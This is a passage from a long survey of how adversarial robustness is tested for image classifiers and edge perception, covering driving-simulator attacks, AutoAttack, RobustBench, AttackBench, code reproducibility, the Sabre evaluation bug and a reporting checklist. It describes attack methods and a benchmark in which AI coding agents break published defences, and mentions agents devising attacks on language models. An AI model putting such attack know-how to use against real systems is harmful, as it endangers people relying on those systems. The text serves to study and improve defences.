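Blurring every frame clearly stopped both systems from driving properly. The smaller differences are much less certain because *AD²* gives one score for each setting and reports no repeat runs. A single collision can lower the score by 40 points, and a slight change in steering can alter the traffic for the rest of the drive.

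Other results look like chance. Interfuser scored 74.24 without an attack because it drove too cautiously and ran out of time, yet it scored 100 in three of the nine tests with simulated electromagnetic interference. Under an attack that adds imaginary objects to the picture, with a budget of 4/255, Transfuser scored 23.4 when the attack altered every frame but only 1.1 when it altered every fourth frame.

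*AD²* also proposes a small network that detects attacks by comparing images from three cameras at two successive moments. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly. The samples came from a different route than the training data but involved the same three attacks, and the attacker did not know about the detector. The detector ran on saved images, so the test does not show whether an alarm would have prevented a crash.

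The detector raised no false alarms in 1,780 ordinary samples, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%. If that rate applied independently to every frame, a car would have about two false alarms a minute. The detector would be unusable if each one triggered an emergency stop.

Repeating the drives should be fairly easy because the paper names the simulator version, the route and both driving systems. A new team should run each setting many times with different random seeds, publish the seeds, and report the spread of scores as well as the average. It should also connect the detector to the controller and compare complete drives with and without the detector.

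### Sign attacks since the car tests

Two attacks from late 2025 suggest that newer work has adopted system-level testing only in part. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) places patches around the edge of a sign and reports success rates of up to 90%. It treats sign recognition as classifying a single picture and aims for a wrong label. Wang and colleagues point out that the outcome of such an attack depends on whether a later reading replaces the one in the car's memory. If it does, the last reading before a speed-limit sign matters most; otherwise, the first does. A success rate measured on separate pictures therefore cannot show whether the attack would succeed on a car.

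Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced DiffSign in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. It uses an image generator to make posters that detectors classify as road signs but most people do not. They tested it on two commercial cars with ten drives per scenario, and it worked 97% of the time. Following the advice of Wang and colleagues, they cleared the car's memory after each drive so that a sign stored during one run could not count as a success in the next.

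Ma and colleagues' headline figure of 83.3% is still a share of video frames. At night, the fake stop sign worked in 47.8% of frames, and they say that memorisation could raise the success rate to 100% for the whole system. That is plausible for a fake sign, but they do not calculate SysAA or test the fake stop sign on a car at night.

They also ran a closed-loop test in CARLA, with ten runs from random starting positions. The car stopped for the DiffSign poster every time but never for SIB's fake stop sign, because it detected SIB's sign too late to react. SysAA would not reflect this difference, since it counts a detection at 5 metres the same as one at 30. An evaluation therefore needs to record both whether and when the car first accepts the sign.

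Ma and colleagues tested three of the patch defences from the person-detector benchmark against DiffSign. NutNet reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, compared with 58% for SAC and 83% for NAPGuard. But an attacker with a 44% chance of success on each of five independent attempts would still have a 94% chance of faking a sign at least once. A test that counted only blocked attacks would have ranked NutNet first, even though it cut the detection of genuine signs to 4%, while NAPGuard kept it at 97%.

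## Shared attack suites: AutoAttack, RobustBench and AttackBench

In the stop-sign test by Chen and colleagues, Auto-PGD did less damage than random noise, although it is designed to work without tuning. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines Auto-PGD with other attacks into AutoAttack, a suite whose settings stay the same for every network. Anyone can run the suite on a new defence and compare the result with published ones. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds every weakness.

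### The four attacks

In ordinary PGD, the evaluator chooses the step size, and a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong. Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size automatically, starting at twice the perturbation budget. With a budget of 8/255, the first step is 16/255, long enough to move a pixel value from one edge of the permitted range to the other. The ten short steps in the original test of Ensemble Diversity could not cross that range.

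In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in this order:

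1. APGD with cross-entropy, the loss that developers normally use in training.
2. APGD with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that Croce and Hein designed to resist gradient masking. This attack aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, again trying nine labels.
4. Square, the random search described earlier, with 5,000 queries per image.

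Cross-entropy fails on extremely confident networks because its gradient rounds to zero, as Gupta and Ajanthan found with binary weights. DLR avoids this by dividing one gap between scores by another:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{w-s}{h_1-h_3}.$$

Here $s$ is the score of the correct class, $w$ is the highest score of any wrong class, and $h_1$ and $h_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 12 and the next two score 9 and 2, the loss is −3/10, or −0.3. Multiplying every score by 100 makes the network far more confident but leaves the loss at −0.3. The loss rises above zero once a wrong class overtakes the correct one. AutoAttack's version replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with a chosen wrong class and adjusts the denominator. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD left accuracy at 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.00% with DLR.

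Because the settings are fixed, a difference between two scores reflects the networks rather than the testers' skill. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) departed slightly from the standard test by leaving out FAB and using a quarter of the test images, which gave scores about half a point above those on the public leaderboard. It retested rival defences in the same way, so its own comparison is fair. But the top two CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard's project page are only 0.61 points apart, so a reader who compared the paper's scores with the leaderboard's could easily rank networks in the wrong order.

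### Scoring each image against every attack

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Suppose a network classifies ten images correctly, but attack A fools it on images 1 to 3 and attack B fools it on images 3 to 5. Each attack alone leaves robust accuracy at 70%, so the average is also 70%. But an attacker with both can fool the network on images 1 to 5, so robust accuracy is at most 50%. DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, reported averages over attacks, which Croce and colleagues list among its shortcomings.

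The table gives accuracy for three CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested, at a budget of about 8/255.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four combined | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
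| k-Winners Take All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

For bilateral adversarial training, the four separate scores average 47%, but the combined score is 29.35%. Two weak attacks account for most of that gap, and combining all four lowers the score by less than two points compared with FAB alone. A varied suite is useful mainly because evaluators don't have to guess which attack will fail. Square was the weakest attack on the first two networks but the strongest on k-Winners Take All, where FAB didn't fool the network on any image.

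To save time, AutoAttack runs each attack only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed. In the ten-image example, attack B would receive seven images and fool the network on two. The running score is therefore a poor measure of how strong the later attacks are. A tutorial by Croce and colleagues starts with 46 correctly classified images. APGD with cross-entropy fools the network on 19 of them, and APGD with DLR on only one of the remaining 27. If APGD with DLR had run first, it might have succeeded on most of the 19 too.

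### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, nearly all from recent leading conferences. Of the 49 networks without randomness, 48 had lower accuracy under attack than their developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. One handwritten-digit network's accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. The result for the remaining network was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which its developers had obtained with an attack that used much more computation, with 200 steps and 180 restarts.

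They also tested nine randomised networks, averaging 20 gradients at each step. All nine scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

The sample leaves out defences whose developers did not reply or could not supply a network or code, so these counts do not measure the failure rate of all published defences. Still, routine testing with APGD with DLR alone would have lowered the published figure for 45 of the 49 networks. This attack was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, while APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

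### What RobustBench accepts

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, with a library of networks that anyone can download. To be listed, developers must publish a paper and give the organisers their trained weights, which can stay private. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. RobustBench has separate rankings for changes limited by their L2 size.

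RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence:

- Networks whose gradients are mostly zero, for example because they quantise the input. An attacker can get round this with BPDA, but has to choose a suitable substitute for each defence.
- Networks with random components. Averaging gradients does not always suffice, and the same image may get different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy itself needs another definition.
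- Networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image, as Defense-GAN does. Computing gradients through that process is very difficult or expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often only obstruct the attack. They accept that excluding these defences may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test appears. The bias is considerable for edge devices. SHIELD picks its compression settings at random, JPEG and 8-bit arithmetic both round values, and diffusion purification adds noise. Of the main classifier defences discussed so far, only adversarial training clearly qualifies. A developer of a lightweight preprocessing step therefore cannot get it ranked, and its absence from the leaderboard is not evidence of whether it works.

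AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness for networks that meet the rules. When Croce and colleagues restarted the Square attack 30 times on k-Winners Take All, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks. Such a drop is a well-known sign of gradient masking.

### Its standing in 2026

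Testing a defence on AutoAttack has become an unwritten rule, according to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes the suite as RobustBench's standard tool. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust networks in RobustBench's four main rankings. The most popular ranking, CIFAR-10 at 8/255, has 98 networks dating from 2018 to 2024, so it may be missing newer work. Its best score rose from 66.56% in March 2021 to 73.71% in 2024.

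The top-ranked network depends on which accuracy column is used. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the top network, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. On the project page, MeanSparse is second at 73.10%, behind the network with 73.71%. RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached, so another attack probably found errors on MeanSparse that AutoAttack had missed.

### AttackBench and the code behind an attack

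The same attack can give different results in different software. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. The implementations came from six public libraries and the attacks' original code. For each image, an attack could use up to 2,000 forward passes (which produce scores) and backward passes (which produce gradients) in total, enough for about 1,000 steps of PGD. AttackBench keeps the best adversarial image the attack finds, even if the attack's own code would return a later, worse one.

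To score an attack, AttackBench plots the network's accuracy against the size of the permitted change. A strong attack pushes this curve down quickly and leaves a small area under it. AttackBench then takes, for each image, the smallest successful change that any attack found. The resulting curve serves as the best known attack. An attack's optimality on that network is

$$\xi=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A^{*}},$$

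where $\rho$ is accuracy without an attack, $\varepsilon_0$ is the size of change at which the best known attack brings accuracy to zero, and $A$ and $A^{*}$ are the areas for the attack and for the best known one. If $\rho$ is 0.9 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 10, the product is 9. An attack with an area of 4.5, compared with 3 for the best known one, scores 4.5/6, or 75%. An attack that never works scores 0%. The final score is the average over several networks.

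The table compares implementations of APGD. AdvLib and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) are public libraries.

| Dataset and limit on the change | Stronger version | Weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sum of all changes | 90.9% (inventors' code) | 25.6% (ART) |
| CIFAR-10, largest change to any value | 97.5% (inventors' code) | 77.5% (ART) |
| ImageNet, L2 size | 95.9% (AdvLib) | 36.2% (inventors' code) |
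| ImageNet, largest change to any value | 97.0% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (inventors' code) |

Cinà and colleagues trace ART's low scores on CIFAR-10 to a default setting. ART starts the attack from five random points, while the other versions start from one, so it uses up its 2,000 passes before trying smaller changes. Without that limit, the same code might get much better results. For ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues note that the inventors' code uses the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib uses the DLR loss. This difference is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because those two versions did about equally well on CIFAR-10.

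Optimality and robust accuracy are different measures, so a 20-point difference in the table does not mean that a defence would look 20 points better. But a weak attack implementation does make a defence look more robust than it is, and its user may never notice. A description of an APGD evaluation is therefore incomplete without the library, its version, the loss and the number of restarts. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns against relying on ready-made attack code without checking it, especially for safety-critical or regulated systems.

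### The dispute over fixed suites

The case for a fixed attack suite rests on results like those from 2020, which showed that 13 networks were less robust than reported by more than 10 percentage points. Their developers could have caught these errors by running a public program that required no expertise.

Critics object that a fixed suite is not adapted to the defence it tests. Ensemble Everything Everywhere kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 11.3% under an attack built for that defence. Developers may also end up with defences that happen to stop AutoAttack's four attacks, which is one reason Croce and colleagues invite others to submit adaptive attacks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a later attack, Margin Decomposition, that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. Stronger attacks can therefore still lower AutoAttack's scores, though this count does not show by how much.

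Much of this disagreement arises because people have different defences in mind. For deterministic networks with adversarial training, further attacks have usually changed the figures little. The three leading CIFAR-10 networks in 2021 lost at most 0.06 points when their developers added another attack, though that attack closely resembled those in the suite. When a defence depends on an unusual component, a high AutoAttack score does not establish robustness, and evaluators still need to build a better attack.

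According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises AutoAttack for changing images so strongly that its adversarial examples are easy to detect, and for giving results that depend on image resolution. Easy detection makes AutoAttack a poor test of a detector, because a real attacker would try to fool the detector as well as the classifier, but it does not make AutoAttack a worse test of a classifier alone.

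### Other kinds of change

A RobustBench score for adversarial attacks also covers only one kind of change to the image. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine attack types, each at 20 strengths. Some attacks changed pixel values within the usual limits, while others shifted colours, moved pixels slightly, stretched the image elastically or altered its JPEG encoding. None of the networks had been trained against all nine types.

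Dai and colleagues divide a network's accuracy under each attack by that of a ResNet-18 trained specifically against that attack. A network with 40% accuracy where the ResNet-18 reaches 50% scores 80 out of 100. The best average score over all attacks was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30. Because the ResNet-18's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a score of 3.30 means that at least one attack reduced the network's accuracy to 3.3% or less, compared with 10% for guessing among ten classes.

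A single very strong attack can determine the worst-case score, so 3.30 does not describe typical performance, but it is the relevant figure if the attacker can choose the attack. The networks also ranked differently on average and worst-case scores. The network with the best average had trained on three kinds of pixel budget, while the two with the best worst-case scores had trained on changes limited by a measure of visual similarity and classified only about 72% of unaltered images correctly. Attacks that moved pixels were the hardest to resist, which matters for cameras because a slight bend in a sign or a turn of the head also moves pixels.

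### What carries over to edge perception

Query counting, the warning flag and the practice of keeping the best image found need little modification for edge evaluations. Per-image scoring needs more care because it assumes that the attacker sees each image before choosing an attack, as someone editing a camera's video feed might. Someone wearing a printed patch has to choose one pattern beforehand and keep it for every image, so the lowest score under any single patch, which the patch benchmark reported, is closer to the real risk from that attacker.

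The networks carry over less well. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels square and show one object each, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a network would find a distant pedestrian in a street scene. The leading networks are also far too large for small devices. The best network of ResNet-18 size on the project page keeps 58.50% accuracy under attack, 15 points below the leader, and its roughly 11 million weights would take about 11 MB in 8-bit form, far more than a typical microcontroller can hold. Dai and colleagues found that ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally withstood several kinds of attack better than larger ResNets, but they tested no network small enough for a microcontroller.

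A tester can evaluate an 8-bit network by running AutoAttack on the full-precision original and then testing the quantised version on the resulting images, as Costa and Pinto did. Even Square, the AutoAttack component that needs no gradients, would be impractical to run on the device. If a board takes 2.4 seconds per frame, 5,000 queries take 3 hours and 20 minutes for one image.

RobustBench also does not model a sensor, so the attacker edits pixel values directly. It sets no time limit either, so a network that answers within 100 milliseconds ranks no higher for doing so. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

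The accuracy that robust networks lose on ordinary images matters more on a device that attackers rarely target. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 networks averaged 87.49% without an attack, 7.59 points below ordinary networks of the same or similar design, and 53.44% under AutoAttack. An ordinary network scores about 95% without an attack and 0% under AutoAttack. On these averages, the robust network gets more images right overall only if at least one image in eight is an attack. An owner may still prefer it because one missed stop sign can do more harm than many minor errors, but should know how much accuracy it loses on ordinary images.

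### GARD and Armory

The US defence research agency, DARPA, tried to build shared tests closer to real use through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. At the launch, DARPA (2019) complained that existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance. Its example was an altered stop sign that a car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit. On the programme page, DARPA also criticises simple measures that may have little to do with security and promises scenario-based tests.

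The main result was Armory, a test bed that packages an evaluation's code and the exact libraries it needs in a software container. Another team can then run the same attack on the same data without rebuilding the set-up. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists Armory alongside ART and APRICOT, a dataset for studying how physical patches affect object detectors. Recorded patches make a test repeatable, but testers cannot adapt them to defences that appeared after the patches were printed.

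GARD also released practice material from Google Research, with "test dummies" that each represent a common idea for a defence. According to DARPA (2021), the material was meant to teach researchers to avoid common mistakes in their evaluations.

Armory is a containerised test bed. The copy of its front page held by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, carries a notice restricting the repository to teams in the GARD programme. The index lists 73 open issues and no code changes for more than two years.

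## Re-running published defences from their code

Armory packed an evaluation into a container with the libraries it needs. Most defences come with a plain code repository at best, which may stop working once its libraries are a few years old. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to run many of these repositories to find defences on which to test AI agents. They were not measuring reproducibility, but their record of what they had to discard is useful evidence about it.

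### From 1,652 papers to 46

Carlini and colleagues started with about 612,000 papers from a preprint server. A simple text classifier kept just over 10,000 that seemed to concern adversarial machine learning, and GPT-4o, a language model, narrowed these to 1,652 that might describe a defence. The researchers then dropped papers without a link to code and checked the rest by hand, which left 211 defences that had code and differed substantially from one another. They got 46 of these to run. Most of the others still did not work after a few hours of effort.

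The failures usually had mundane causes. Some code depended on very old libraries, such as TensorFlow 0.11. Other repositories lacked instructions for training the network or installing the libraries.

The ratio of 46 to 1,652 (2.8%) is not a reproduction rate, because many papers were excluded for reasons other than broken code. Carlini and colleagues set the GPT-4o filter to miss as few defences as possible, so the 1,652 include many papers on other subjects. They also include papers without code, which nobody tried to run. Others were dropped, whether or not their code worked, because they resembled a defence already on the list. For example, dozens of papers vary adversarial training in ways that make no difference to an attacker, and the benchmark needed only a few of them.

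The 211 are a better denominator because the team tried to run them, and 46 of 211 is 22%. But the sample favours unusual defences, and the limit of a few hours was informal. Some developers helped the team get their defences working, and the collection includes third-party versions, so the original release was not always enough for success. The list of 46 also repeats two titles, leaving 44 distinct papers. Above all, the team gives no rule for how closely a result had to match the published one, so the 22% measures whether code worked more than whether it confirmed a claim.

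Carlini and colleagues state that they are not calling the other papers wrong, and that in many cases they simply could not install the right libraries. A defence whose code no longer runs may still work as its developers said, but outsiders cannot check its robustness figure without rebuilding the defence, as Li and colleagues did with four patch defences.

### Why released code fails

In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) used a pre-planned method to check all 744 papers that trained a machine-learning model and appeared at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They spent at most an hour setting up and debugging each released program. About 60% of the papers had no code, and 56% of the available programs would not run. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), which reuses these data, reports that only 20%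 of the tested repositories reproduced the published results.

Most of these papers are not about defending image classifiers, so the rates may not apply to those defences. More of the programs would probably have run with a longer time limit. Still, the study separately measures how often code exists, how often it runs and how often its output agrees with the paper.

Many failures would have been easy to prevent. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) tested 18 programs from papers on using language models to confirm software vulnerabilities, and ten ran to completion. The most common fault, affecting five programs, was that the list of required libraries was not where it should have been. Where a usable list existed, installing the missing libraries took a median of 42 seconds, but four programs also needed outside services or datasets.

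Code that runs can still produce the wrong number. *ReproBridge* (2026) lists other details that a release often leaves implicit, including the intended configuration, a working data loader and the way raw outputs become a reported score. The scoring method can change a defence's result considerably. If a program prints "correct" or "wrong" for each attacked image, its output does not show whether the paper computed its score over all images or only over those the network classified correctly before the attack.

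AI agents have greatly reduced the effort of large-scale checks. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents fully reproduced 266 papers (12%) and contradicted or disputed at least one claim in 23%. These figures should also be read with caution, because an automated judge assessed the results, some tests ran at a reduced scale, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

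### Agents that attack defences

*AutoAdvExBench* gives an agent the defence's code, a working way to run it, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 0.3 of the pixel range for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The agent can write and run any program, and must return 1,000 altered images within the budget. Giving the agent the paper as well did not help, and sometimes made the attack worse.

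The benchmark has 51 implementations from research repositories and 24 simplified ones from a Google self-study course, apparently the practice material that GARD released. The simplified versions use the same ideas in short, readable code, so comparing the two sets shows how much of the difficulty comes from untidy code.

The agent works through four steps:

1. Make the defence accept an image and return its scores.
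2. Make that calculation differentiable, replacing any step that blocks the gradient.
3. Run a single-step attack to check that the gradient points somewhere useful.
4. Extend this to an iterative attack such as PGD.

In an early-2025 version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best single model on research code, completed the first step for 31 of the 51 implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. The largest loss, 20 implementations, came at the first step, before the attack began. In one case, an agent had a step with no gradient and invented one that added up the pixels. The software accepted the invented gradient, but it was useless for finding adversarial examples.

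An attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its level on unaltered images. In the version published at ICML in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the research implementations. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%. The two models were almost equal on the simplified defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the research implementations.

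Some of the remaining 63% are defences that really do keep more than half their accuracy, so not all of them are failures by the agents. Mądry and colleagues' network classifies about 87% of unaltered images correctly and 44.04% under AutoAttack. That is just over half its original accuracy, so AutoAttack would also fail on this network by the same criterion. The benchmark includes several adversarially trained networks, so even a perfect attacker would score well below 100%.

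The 2025 figures also do not describe current coding agents, which have improved a great deal since then. *Claudini* (2026) reports that coding agents devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The gap between agents' results on tidy and untidy code has probably narrowed, but measuring it would require running the benchmark again with current agents.

### What a cheap attack can settle

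In the early-2025 tests, an attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At that price, a developer can try several agents before submitting a paper, and a reviewer can ask to see the results. The tester can check a successful attack without trusting the agent by measuring the changes to the images and running them through the original defence. The tester also needs to check that the defence attacked matches the published one, because Carlini and colleagues simplified some defences and may have chosen poor settings. They warn against treating a success in the benchmark as conclusive.

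A failed attack is much harder to interpret. None of the agents in the early-2025 tests broke any of the 16 implementations written for TensorFlow 1, mostly because they kept calling functions it lacks, so these failures are not evidence that the defences are robust. Ensemble Everything Everywhere kept 83.7% accuracy against the best agent, although Zhang and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy to 10.9% by hand.

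If reviewers accepted an agent's failure to break a defence as evidence of robustness, they would reward code that is difficult to run. They can avoid this by asking which of the four steps the agent reached. If it never got the defence to classify an image, its failure is not evidence of robustness. If it obtained useful gradients and found the planted adversarial examples described earlier but still could not break the defence, its failure is some evidence, though developers could also keep adjusting a defence until one particular agent fails.

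### The line that hid Sabre's weakness

At IEEE S&P 2024, a major computer-security conference, Diallo and Patras presented Sabre, a defence that filters and reconstructs an image before passing it to the classifier. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini showed that an error in the evaluation code accounted for Sabre's apparent robustness.

Sabre's paper reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) explains for general readers why this result already looked wrong. With changes that large, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, since no pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. A classifier has to give all these squares the same label, so with ten classes it can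 be right only about 10% of the time.

Another paper reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. According to Carlini, the developers attributed the increase to the defence removing noise from the images. But an attacker would have done more damage by leaving the images alone, so the paper's attack was clearly weak.

These signs showed that the evaluation was faulty, and the released code made it possible to find the fault and measure Sabre's actual robustness. The code computed the attack's gradient with BPDA, which is meant for steps that have no usable gradient, such as rounding. Sabre's filtering did have a usable gradient, but BPDA replaced it with a substitute, so the attack did not use it.

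In an extreme case, a processing step could turn every picture into a negative, so that brightening a pixel would darken it for the classifier. An attack that treated the step as if it did nothing would push every pixel in the wrong direction, and the defence would look almost perfectly robust.

Carlini removed the BPDA wrapper from one line, so that the attack followed the real gradient. Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0%.

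### Two repairs to Sabre

According to Carlini, the developers replied that their first code release had been incomplete, and published a new version. The new code rounds pixel values before classification, a step the paper had not described. The number of decimal places depends on the budget setting. At 0.3, the code rounds to whole numbers, which turns every pixel black or white. At 8/255, it keeps one decimal place.

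This time the attack needed BPDA, because rounding blocks the gradient, but the evaluation code did not use it there. Carlini added it, again by changing one line, and broke the new version.

The developers said they had left the rounding out of the paper for lack of space and because it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini objects that a component needed to stop an attack belongs in the paper. He is a party to the dispute, but he is right on this point, because another team could have followed the paper exactly, built the defence without the rounding, and tested a version its developers no longer defended.

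They also told Carlini that CIFAR-10 needed a further change. He asked for it six times in six weeks and then approached the conference's programme chairs, without success. Meanwhile, no outsider could check the claim that the defence now worked. The code arrived in late May 2024, about three weeks after he had published his attack. He broke the new version, which changed about 300 lines, by disabling one line.

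*AutoAdvExBench* includes three versions of Sabre. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced the first version's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.1% and the third's from 87.9% to 18.6%, but no agent got the second below 99%. Carlini's attacks were already public, so the model may have been trained on them. Even so, a check costing a few dollars might have exposed the original error before publication.

Rerunning the code alone would probably not have exposed the fault in Sabre's evaluation. Olszewski and colleagues point out that errors in the original code carry over into the results of a reproduction study. Someone who ran the evaluation in Sabre's first release would presumably have obtained the same high score, and a committee that checks whether code produces the published numbers could have approved it. Finding the fault required a reader to compare the attack with the defence line by line, or at least to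 notice the impossible score at 0.5.

### What a usable release contains

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends releasing a study's code with the exact library versions and data split, and recording the environment and random seeds. A robustness claim requires several further details, because the result depends on the attack as well as the model.

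| What to release | What another team can do with it |
|---|---|
| Trained weights | Test the same network, without training a new one that may behave differently |
| Exact environment | Start the code without guessing which library versions it needs |
| Random seeds and settings | Repeat the random choices in the defence and the attack |
| Attack code | Check how the attack computes its gradients |
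| Adversarial images | Confirm their size and effect without rerunning the attack |
| Result for each image under each attack | Combine attacks image by image and compare defences on the same images |

A container is the safest way to preserve a software environment, though an old container may not support new graphics cards. For a small device, the developer should also include the converted 8-bit model file, since a different converter may produce a different network. A company that cannot publish its weights can still give them to an outside tester, as RobustBench allows.

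Publishing one seed lets another team repeat that run, but does not show whether the result was lucky. For a randomised defence, the developer should publish results from several seeds. Runs with the same seed still do not always match exactly, because some graphics-card operations add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding.

Attack code needs as much scrutiny as the defence. Carlini had to correct his attack on stochastic activation pruning after a flaw turned up in his copy of the defence. Releasing code for both the attack and the defence lets attackers and defenders find each other's mistakes.

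The adversarial images are the easiest item to publish and perhaps the most neglected. A thousand CIFAR-10 images take about 3 MB uncompressed, and a thousand ImageNet images at 224 by 224 pixels take about 150 MB. Anyone can subtract the originals from them and see whether a change exceeds the budget, which would quickly have caught the bug in the first re-evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere. The files must use a lossless format because JPEG compression would alter the perturbation. If the attack produced fractional pixel values such as 120.4, the developer should round them to whole numbers, as normal image files require, and test the images again before reporting a score.

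Results for each image also show whether a small difference between two defences is likely to be due to chance, which the overall percentages alone cannot. Suppose defence A gets 85% of 1,000 attacked images right and defence B gets 83%, a difference of 20 images. If A alone is right on 20 images and B alone is right on none, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If A alone is right on 110 and B alone on 90, the same difference could easily be due to chance.

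The release should also include failed attacks. The public web page *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* provides the log of each agent's attempt on each defence in the benchmark, including the failed attempts. Readers can see whether an agent attacked the defence and failed, or never attacked it because it spent the whole session trying to install TensorFlow.

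## Four recent edge defences checked against a reporting list

Most readers of a defence paper will never run its code, but they can check whether it reports what a tester would need to know. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) includes a checklist for this purpose. This section applies such a check to four defences published in 2026 for microcontrollers, vision sensors and cars.

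### The 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues included each item on the list because it would have revealed the flaw in broken evaluations they knew of. The main items fall into three groups.

- **Threat model:** State the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Justify the perturbation budget.
- **Attack strength:** Attack the complete defence with a loss that suits it. Add a transfer attack, an attack that uses no gradients and one that sees only labels. Double the number of steps and confirm that the success rate doesn't rise. Raise the budget until the attack always succeeds. Try any new attack on a defence that other researchers have already broken, and look for the signs of a failed attack described earlier.
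- **Results and release:** Report accuracy without an attack. If the defence rejects suspicious inputs, show how many ordinary inputs it rejects at each setting. Publish the attack settings, the code and the exact trained model, with one command that runs the whole defence on a single input.

The single command matters because developers usually write code to process thousands of images quickly, but someone starting an attack needs a simple version that is certainly correct.

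Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and they consider withstanding such an attacker a bare minimum. They also advise against relying only on the single-step attack, which its inventors never meant as a strong test.

Carlini and colleagues call the list's items neither necessary nor sufficient, so the list is not a scoring system. They note that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences of the time, did not satisfy every item. A useless defence could still satisfy them all. If a paper omits an item, readers can't judge that point, but the omission is not evidence that the defence fails.

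### What an edge device adds

The 2019 list says little about the machine that runs the network. An evaluation of an edge defence should also state the device, runtime and numeric precision, as described earlier for quantised networks, and four more items:

- **Sensor and preprocessing:** how the picture reaches the network, and whether the attacker changed the scene, the sensor's signal or stored pixels.
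- **Latency and energy under attack:** the time and energy per frame when the attacker is trying to trigger the defence.
- **False alarms on clean input:** the rate per frame, and the number per hour at the product's frame rate.
- **Effect on the whole system:** what the car, gate or warning sign does differently.

Developers often measure latency and energy only on ordinary input. Suppose a camera runs an extra check on suspicious frames, and the check uses as much energy as the network. If 1% of ordinary frames look suspicious, the check adds 1% to energy use. An attacker who makes every frame look suspicious nearly doubles energy use, and could drain a battery without causing a wrong label.

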